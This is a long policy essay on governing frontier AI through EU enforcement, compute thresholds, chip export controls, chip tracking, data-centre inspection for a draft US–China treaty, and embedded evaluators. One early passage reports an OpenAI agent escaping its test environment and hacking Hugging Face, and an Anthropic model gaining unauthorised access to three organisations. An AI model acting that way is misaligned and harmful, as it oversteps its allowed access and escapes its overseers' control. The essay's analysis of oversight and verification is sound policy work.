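The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the new powers of the Commission's AI Office: it can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

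The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* reports that the Commission asked how developers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release.

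By October the office was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews article, describes an OpenAI agent that escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents.

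A report on training compute would not have warned anyone about either incident, because it gives the size and date of a run, and the trouble came from what finished models did with the freedom and tools they had. The EU threshold was still useful because it had already settled which developers had to answer to the Commission about security and monitoring. Someone has to evaluate those answers, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. They can question a dozen frontier developers in some depth, but they would struggle if the number of models above the threshold kept growing.

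### Is training compute worth counting?

The case for compute thresholds relies on a chain of correlations. More training compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors tends to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage. Heim and Koessler accept that every correlation is imperfect and call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Several techniques weaken the proxy further. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. If the small model has 8 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, only 7% of the EU threshold, even if the model has acquired many of the larger model's skills. Better data can also produce a more capable model from the same number of tokens. Compute needs fall each year as well, which puts still more models below a fixed threshold.

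Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The model in the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP example would then be as capable as one trained with between 3 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A model below the EU threshold could therefore perform like one above the old American threshold.

Capability can also come from inference. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses 100 times as much compute as one that writes 1,000, and often solves harder problems, but its training total doesn't include this extra compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) says regulators concentrated on training because "for a time, training compute was where capability was made." The paper surveys 20 ways to govern inference. Commercial platforms already have many of the necessary tools, but these give much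 weaker protection against a determined adversary or a model running on someone's own machines.

Heim and Koessler nevertheless defend compute thresholds as a first filter. Their best argument is that a developer knows its planned compute before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips and budget for them. Capability tests require a finished model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Compute is also easy to calculate, and an outsider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Since compute costs money, a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

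On this view, crossing a threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already treats large online platforms similarly. A platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks it creates, although reaching that size doesn't by itself show that the platform is dangerous.

This is a good defence of the reporting duties in the EU Act and the old American order, since a developer whose harmless model is caught by the filter only has to do some paperwork and testing, which is a tolerable burden. It is a weaker defence of using compute to decide what to prohibit, as the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would do for the largest runs, because a run above that threshold would be banned without further assessment. The filter also misses any dangerous model below the threshold,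 so it needs a second criterion, such as results on capability tests.

Even a useful threshold needs occasional adjustment. It may need to fall as training becomes more efficient, or rise if cheaper chips bring more and smaller developers above it or experience shows that most models near it are harmless. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, which would reduce the workload of the 36 evaluators but exempt many models that they can now question.

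### Runs that nobody reports

Reporting depends on the honesty of the people who report, and Ansari found no independent technical check in the EU or the United States that would expose a false figure or an unreported run. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which may help because dozens of employees are likely to know the true size of a large run.

Officials could check developers' reports against cloud providers' records, but those records are least independent for the developers that matter most. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so both reports would come from Google. Heim and colleagues therefore want the rules to cover a company's internal computing. That would close a legal loophole, but officials would still be relying on information from a single company.

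A developer can also rent computing power from several providers and stay below the reporting threshold at each. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total, because an unusually high rate can reveal a large run before any single provider sees all of it. Adding up the customer's use across providers would still require competing cloud companies, some of them in different countries, to send their records to the same office.

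Private clusters are the largest gap in these reports. A company or government that buys chips and installs them in its own building has no rental provider to identify it and no rental bills to examine. If it doesn't report itself, officials would have to learn about the cluster from someone else, such as the power company that supplies it or the firm that sold it the chips.

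## Can AI chips be tracked after they are sold?

At Level 3, officials, or companies acting for them, record where each AI chip is and who holds it. This could reveal private clusters that never appear in a cloud company's bills. The record is easiest to start at the factory, because TSMC makes most advanced AI chips and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply nearly all the fast memory packaged with them. After that, the chips pass through many more companies. A server builder typically mounts eight chips in a machine, a distributor sells the machine, perhaps to another distributor, and a data centre installs it and rents it out by the hour. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has to track the chips. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, BIS has so few resources that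 stopping smugglers has proved almost impossible.

### Export licences

An export licence lets a seller send a particular product to a particular buyer, and Western governments required such licences for computers during the Cold War. The current American controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. In January 2026, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened them by ending the presumption that officials would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200, the successor to the H100, to China, and officials now decide case by case.

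A licence rule also has to define which buyers count as Chinese. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes guidance from May that applies the rules to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo (the government's "D:5" list). A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rules by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore.

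Until November 2026, however, the same company could legally rent the chips. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A new rule, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), narrows that gap. BIS announced it in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or the other embargoed countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption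 for qualifying American-owned buyers. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the commerce secretary considers the risk of diversion in those countries "higher-than-normal".

The rule sets "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. To get this figure for a chip, multiply its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800:

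12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, or a quarter of the EU threshold. The rule therefore covers rentals far smaller than a frontier training run. It adds up the capacity of data centres networked to work as one, which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a job among a single operator's sites. But it depends on what the seller knows about a data centre's customers, and a customer can hide behind a front company. It also exempts some recommendation systems that online shops and social media use.

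The same rule formally abolished most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights, the files that chips produce when they train a model. American policy is now stricter than before, however, about access to rented chips.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model on machines overseas but lets foreigners use it through a website or an app. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already published. China would thus leave remote access open just as the United States restricts it, but the two rules have different aims. China's draft is mainly meant to keep know-how at home, and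 a foreigner who uses a model through an app doesn't receive its weights.

### How many chips reach China anyway?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so analysts start from cases that journalists and prosecutors have uncovered, add evidence from resale markets, and allow for smuggling that went undetected. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because so little is known about the undetected cases.

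The Financial Times reported in July 2025, based on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, that about $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. If a chip costs $50,000 as part of a finished server, that is 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year at the same pace. This is the same order of magnitude as the think tank's figure, which is some reassurance, though both rely partly on what traders in an illegal market said they had sold. Either total would be enough for a few training runs of 10^26 FLOP if a single buyer got all the chips, but smugglers sell to many buyers.

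A single large case could invalidate these estimates. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and a Chinese company, Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. At $50,000 each, $12 billion buys 240,000 chips. A tenth of them would be 24,000, nearly enough for the 29,000-chip run.

### Registers and site visits

A register of owners would work like a vehicle registry. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number, and every later owner would have to report selling, moving or destroying the chip. The register alone wouldn't reveal that a buyer had lied, but inspectors could check the chips they find against it.

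The most developed American plan for tracking AI chips after sale is the Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would allow but not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because a future treaty could use it. This seems right, since the history of several million chips would be hard to reconstruct later.

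An inspector then has to visit the site, but doesn't need to check every machine. If a tenth of the site's chips are missing, a random sample of 30 serial numbers has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The inspector should read the serial numbers from the chips themselves, because anyone can move a label to another machine.

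Visits are less useful when the owner knows the date. Rehman objects that a smuggler could move things around before the bill's "periodic" audits, which is why nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The owner of a half-empty data centre could borrow chips for a day, although moving thousands of them between buildings would be slow and conspicuous. Another option is to inspect the data centre before the sale. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a scheme in which a foreign data centre that meets security requirements can get approval in advance, and exporters can then ship to it without a licence for each order.

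### Timing a signal

Location verification replaces most visits with a measurement. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark times the round trip. The number is new each time, so the chip can't prepare its answer in advance. The chip's clock doesn't matter because the landmark does the timing.

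Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds gives:

greatest possible distance in km = 200 × *t* ÷ 2

A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km from the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and every router adds a delay. The table shows what different response times would mean for a landmark in Singapore, which is about 2,000 km from the southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province.

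| Round trip | Greatest distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore or its immediate neighbours in Malaysia and Indonesia |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | Anywhere from Kuala Lumpur to Jakarta, but not Hainan or mainland China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Most of South-East Asia, and possibly Hainan |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | As far away as Beijing |

A smuggler can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip in Shanghai that relays its answers through Singapore therefore still fails the test. The maximum distance for a given reply time depends on the medium. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would assume that a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip could be up to 1,500 km away. In the Singapore example, this limit still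 excludes Hainan.

The method needs much faster replies near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within about 1.4 milliseconds to prove that it hadn't crossed the border, and ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay. A slow reply could mean that the chip is in China or that an honest owner has a bad connection. Officials would need many landmarks and a rule for how many slow replies justify a visit.

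A fast reply proves that something holding the chip's secret key is within the circle. If a smuggler extracts the key and copies it to a cheap computer in Malaysia, that computer can answer on time while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Extracting a key from well-designed hardware is difficult, but a state that owns thousands of the chips has enough to ruin some while learning how. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* points out that a draft of the Chip Security Act did not settle how to verify location once someone has broken into the chip's protected area, or what should happen to users who fake the signal.

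Even an accurate reply doesn't show who is using the chip. Before November, a Chinese company could rent a thousand H100s in Johor, near Singapore, and all of them would have passed a location test. The reply also doesn't show what the chip is computing, which takes other instruments to determine.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that when he raised the technical measures with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and adds that Nvidia put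 nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

Foster has an interest in the answer and is describing a private conversation, but other evidence supports him. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that prototypes already run on H100s. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that Google tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, citing two people with direct knowledge.

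The two sides are partly answering different questions. Google controls the buildings, the network and the chips, so nobody on site is trying to cheat. Timing an H100 is also an easy engineering problem when its owner cooperates. Nobody has shown that the method works across millions of chips when some owners are trying to defeat it. Trade associations want that proof before the law takes effect, and the Action Fund replies that no one can test a system at global scale without deploying it. A sensible approach is to start with cheap software checks, treat their results as leads for inspectors, and see how smugglers respond.

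#### What the bill would require

The Chip Security Act would allow this approach but not require it. According to Newsroom America, inspections, company statements or location signals could satisfy the Act. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so tracking could consist only of a company's signed declaration that the chips are still where they should be.

The Act requires the first mechanisms within one year, while the 2025 version allowed 180 days. Companies must also report tampering and any chip that can't be confirmed to be outside the forbidden countries. A second stage covers stronger mechanisms. Rehman calculates that these might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment, which would be the end of 2030.

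By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other export-control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed this defence bill every year for more than half a century. One of the other two bills would stop sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet published the final text. Beijing had condemned the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

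#### What Nvidia does already

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was preparing to answer questions in Congress about how the company's chips had ended up in China. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery, and created posts for a chief compliance officer and a head of national security intelligence.

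Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 chips so far. Even if each one has the power of two and a half H100s, that is about 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The customer also operates the tool, which suits an honest company that wants to prove its compliance, but a shell company that plans to disappear after one delivery has little reason to keep it running. Still, the announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, because Nvidia now requires a form of it from one group of buyers.

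### Chips that need permission to run

With the tools so far, officials can learn that a chip has gone missing, but whoever has it can still use it. Remote authorisation would restrict that use. The chip would hold a counter and the public half of an issuer's signing key, and the issuer would periodically send a signed licence naming the chip and setting an expiry date. Once the licence ran out, the chip would slow down or stop until it received another. HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips* describes an early version of the idea, a "boot lock" that keeps an unauthorised chip from starting.

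The length of the licence determines how much computing a thief can do with stolen chips. With 100-day licences, someone who diverted 29,000 newly authorised H100s could finish a 10^26 FLOP run before the first licence expired. With one-week licences, they could complete only about 7% of the run. But short licences make honest users depend on the issuer, and a fault in its servers could stop everyone's AI systems, including those of hospitals and banks. A thief who stole the signing key could also authorise every smuggled chip.

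No law requires any of this. CSIS notes that the Chip Security Act puts off throttling and similar measures until after a feasibility study. Foster plans a bill next year that would go further by requiring a licence to operate advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

Foreign buyers can object that whoever issues the licences can switch off their data centres. China raised a similar concern before any such chip existed. In July 2025 its internet regulator, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained backdoors for tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. CSIS worries that badly designed tracking rules could erode the trust that keeps foreign customers buying American chips. The objection applies much less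 strongly to location checks, because a chip can answer one by signing a random number, which doesn't give anyone the power to shut it down.

### Chips outside the system

Tracking that starts in late 2027 will miss all chips sold before then, unless their owners agree to add it. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year from 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, it will reach 80 million by the end of 2027. Software updates could add tracking to many of these older chips, and the H100 prototypes suggest that this is practical. Smugglers will refuse the update, but if a register of chips exists, officials can use it to identify those that never report and treat them as suspect. Without the updates, officials have to wait years for the old chips to wear out or become obsolete.

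The Chip Security Act also applies only to chips exported to or moved within foreign countries. Its tracking rules would not cover 29,000 chips that an American company installs in Texas. That is reasonable for a law against smuggling to China, but a regime against dangerous AI would have to track domestic chips too.

Consumer graphics cards are a different sort of gap in chip tracking. On paper, about five of Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming cards match an H100's speed at 16-bit arithmetic. They are poor substitutes in a large training run, which needs far faster links between chips than gaming cards have. Running a finished model on them is much easier. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes if each parameter is compressed to four bits, so it fits on two of these cards, which have 32 gigabytes each. Putting a tracker in every gaming card would require following tens of millions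 of households to catch a few misusers, so level 3 would mean monitoring almost as many people as the widest version of level 5.

American rules have the least influence over chips that China makes for itself. Huawei designs AI processors, and Chinese factories can produce them, though with less advanced equipment than TSMC's. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to use foreign factories. According to Morrison Foerster, a factory must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips, and it now has fewer ways to show otherwise. The rule may slow China down, but it can't put location checks into chips that never leave the country. To count the Huawei chips running in one place, an outsider would have to find the building and persuade China to allow an inspection.

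## What would inspectors check inside a data centre?

At level 4, inspectors enter data centres to find out what the chips are computing. The fullest plan for this is the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, which limits the size of training runs and lets the United States and China check each other's compliance.

### The rules they would enforce

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Developers could keep running existing models but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to retrain them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them have public weights. The draft can't stop people from using these models, so it is meant to stop people from improving them much further.

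The ban is strict enough to cover the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, which at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is about six times the limit but still below the EU threshold. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a facility that the government has declared and inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

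The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. At 50% of their peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s do:

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

At that speed they pass the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days and need about four years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does twice as fast. Ten such unmonitored clusters working together could reach the upper threshold in about five months. The draft therefore counts chips as one cluster if they share a building, work on the same job, or have links faster than 25 gigabits a second.

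A large data centre could break the ban between monthly inspections. The 29,000 H100s that take 100 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP would pass 10^24 FLOP in a day. The draft requires continuous monitoring on site. If inspectors can't establish what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.

An Executive Council would govern the system, with only the United States and China as members at first. It would act only when all its members agreed, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

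A developer planning a training run between the two thresholds would have to show its code and data to the technical body and use only training methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

### Counting chips and limiting their links

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check such rules. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each could in principle check the rules without the others, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

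Inspectors would first count the chips and compare the machines with the register, then install cameras and seals to make sure that nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Its inspectors also compare buildings with their plans during construction, which in a data centre could reveal a hidden room. The chip count shows the maximum amount of computing the site could do, and later checks have to establish how the owner used it.

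The next step is to limit the links between chips. When several groups of chips train one model, each group works on different examples and then sends the others its proposed changes to the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, that is 140 gigabytes per exchange. A group only answering questions sends out text, and even 100,000 tokens a second is less than half a megabyte a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside.

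If inspectors capped the outside link at one megabyte a second, each 140-gigabyte exchange would take about 39 hours. A training run of 100,000 steps, with one exchange per step, would take more than 400 years. But some newer training methods exchange data only once every few hundred steps. With one exchange every 500 steps, the same run would need about 11 months for communication, and compressing the data would shorten that further.

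Slow links between groups of chips also do not stop a single group from training a model by itself. Running at half their peak rate, 128 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in six months without contacting any other chips. Under a limit as low as the draft's, the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would need a way to measure what each group does.

### Metering and recomputing the work

Power sensors and network taps can help measure how much computing the chips do. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the owner declares every large job and inspectors compare the declarations with the readings. Chips that draw more power than the declared jobs should need may also be running undeclared work. A declared job that runs unusually slowly is also suspicious, because an undeclared job may be sharing its chips. The power probe that Gargiulo and Kulp tested can distinguish training from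 inference, but the scheme also requires a good estimate of the amount of computing.

Small errors matter a great deal at a large site. If inspectors can account for 95% of the work done by 10,000 H100s, the remaining 5% is equivalent to 500 chips, which could complete a banned run in about seven weeks. Baker and colleagues accept that external devices work best where a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. Greater precision might require a sensor for every chip, and Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. Network taps could capture all the traffic between chips only if manufacturers redesigned the hardware next to them, and encrypted traffic is unreadable unless the owner shares the key.

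Inspectors can repeat part of a job to check whether the owner described it truthfully, which meters don't show. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit developed this approach in 2023 for policing large training runs. The developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals, along with the code and the data used in between. An inspector picks an interval at random, loads the earlier copy onto a trusted computer, repeats the training and compares the result with the later copy. The two should match closely, though perhaps not exactly, because chips can round numbers slightly differently.

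Checking a small random sample would probably catch a careless cheat. If 5% of the intervals are false, checking 60 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one. In a run with 1,000 intervals, that means repeating 6% of the work. A more careful cheat might pass the test with forged records of training that never took place. Baker and colleagues think further tests could expose such forgeries, but they list developing those tests as an open research problem. Recomputing can't reveal a job that nobody declared, so inspectors also need the meters.

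### Hardware that enforces the rules itself

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would put much of this checking into a device attached to the AI chip. A secure processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips it communicates with. If someone opened the case, the device could destroy the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

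Building the same functions into the AI chip itself would give the clearest view of its work, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop, and 55 flaws researchers found in Intel and AMD security technology in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

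The draft treaty would allow the Executive Council to disable chips remotely if inspectors could not verify their use. Many governments would be nervous about installing such chips, because the same mechanism could also stop permitted work. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Under another of their options, the inspected country would authorise its own chips, and inspectors from the other side would see every authorisation but could not refuse one.

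### Can inspectors check a rule without learning secrets?

Under the draft treaty, inspectors read a developer's training code on site and may not take away any storage devices. This protects the weights fairly well, since nobody can memorise billions of numbers, but it protects a clever training method much less, since an expert might remember it after one reading. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned to the United States and China, so a French developer, for example, would be revealing its work to the governments of two countries with competing companies.

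Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, propose letting computers do the reading. They combine cryptography with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The check would have four steps:

1. Trusted hardware in the developer's data centre makes a short digital fingerprint of the code, data and weights in use, and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectors.
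2. The developer later sends the full files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre, which confirms that they match the fingerprint.
3. The inspectors' tests run on the files there, without either side seeing the other's material.
4. Only the result comes out, such as "pass" or "fail".

A thousand pass-or-fail answers contain 1,000 bits of information. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about a trillion bits, so nobody could steal a model through these answers. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting country supply and secure the computers at the neutral site, while the inspected country controls everything that leaves the building, including radio signals and anything in the staff's pockets.

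Some of the technology already exists. Several AI chips offer "confidential computing", which lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see in full, and Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic. Whether the technology would withstand a foreign intelligence service is much less certain. Neither side can fully examine an advanced chip for hidden functions without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest using simpler chips for the monitoring devices, which the two countries could manufacture together.

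### How much of this is ready?

| Check | What inspectors learn | Readiness | What could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The most computing a site could do | Usable now, if inspectors get access | Chips kept elsewhere |
| Limiting links | Which chips can train together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Training within one group; methods that exchange little data |
| Metering power and traffic | How much work the declarations leave unexplained | Devices possible within months; analysis needs research | Jobs smaller than the margin of error |
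| Recomputing samples | Whether a declared job took place | Needs a computer that both sides trust | Forged records; undeclared jobs |
| Hardware-enabled guarantees | Whether a chip's work fits the rules | Under two years for one add-on version; several years for new chips | Work on chips whose protection someone has broken |

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train efficiently across many small sites and that a treaty would have to cover military and intelligence computing. Scher and Thiergart also found that most methods needed years of research, but they think inspectors with enough physical access could often work without those methods.

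The draft treaty relies on that access. It could start sooner than a scheme based on new hardware, but it requires the United States and China to admit each other's inspectors to their most valuable data centres. The treaty also allows lighter inspection at sites that are sensitive for national security. That may be the only way to get armies and intelligence agencies to agree, but their data centres are the ones a rival government would most want to see.

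### The inspectors already inside AI companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to that of its own staff. They have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows this material to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic has no veto over METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

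In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

An earlier case suggests that outsiders can make a company's public claims more informative by reading its private documents. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the report gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR read that version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The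 public statement was defensible, but METR's correction gave readers a better idea of how close the company was to a factor of 2.

Redactions make such corrections harder to judge because readers can't tell what is missing. METR partly solved this problem in a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Treaty inspectors could make a similar statement about secrets they had agreed to protect.

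*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, METR has too few staff, and some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses. Gyges is right about authority, since METR, unlike the inspectors in the draft treaty, cannot refuse to let a training run begin. But METR's staff can still report a problem that Anthropic would prefer to keep quiet, and removing them afterwards would embarrass the company.

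The embedded assessors also do a different job from treaty inspectors, since they study a company's models and safety practices and have not been asked to account for every chip. Their presence shows that two American companies will give selected outsiders access to secrets on negotiated terms. It is weak evidence that either company, or the US government, would give inspectors from China the same access.

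### Sites that nobody declares

None of these checks helps at a data centre that inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected, so excellent monitoring of declared sites achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgements about detection with the arithmetic above, and its power figures leave out cooling.

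| Hidden H100s | Power draw | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Could others find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 2 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 3 weeks | Unclear |
| 100 | 130 kilowatts | 8 months | With difficulty |
| 16 | 20 kilowatts | 4 years | The draft allows it without monitoring |

The draft's ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP is therefore much harder to enforce than a ban on today's largest runs would be. At 40% of their peak rate, 1,000 chips at a hidden site would need about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than a month to pass 10^24 FLOP.

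Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, because few companies make the chips. Inspectors could compare several years of sales records with the register and ask what happened to any missing chips. This would work well for future production but less well for existing chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for a thousand hidden sites with 100 chips each.

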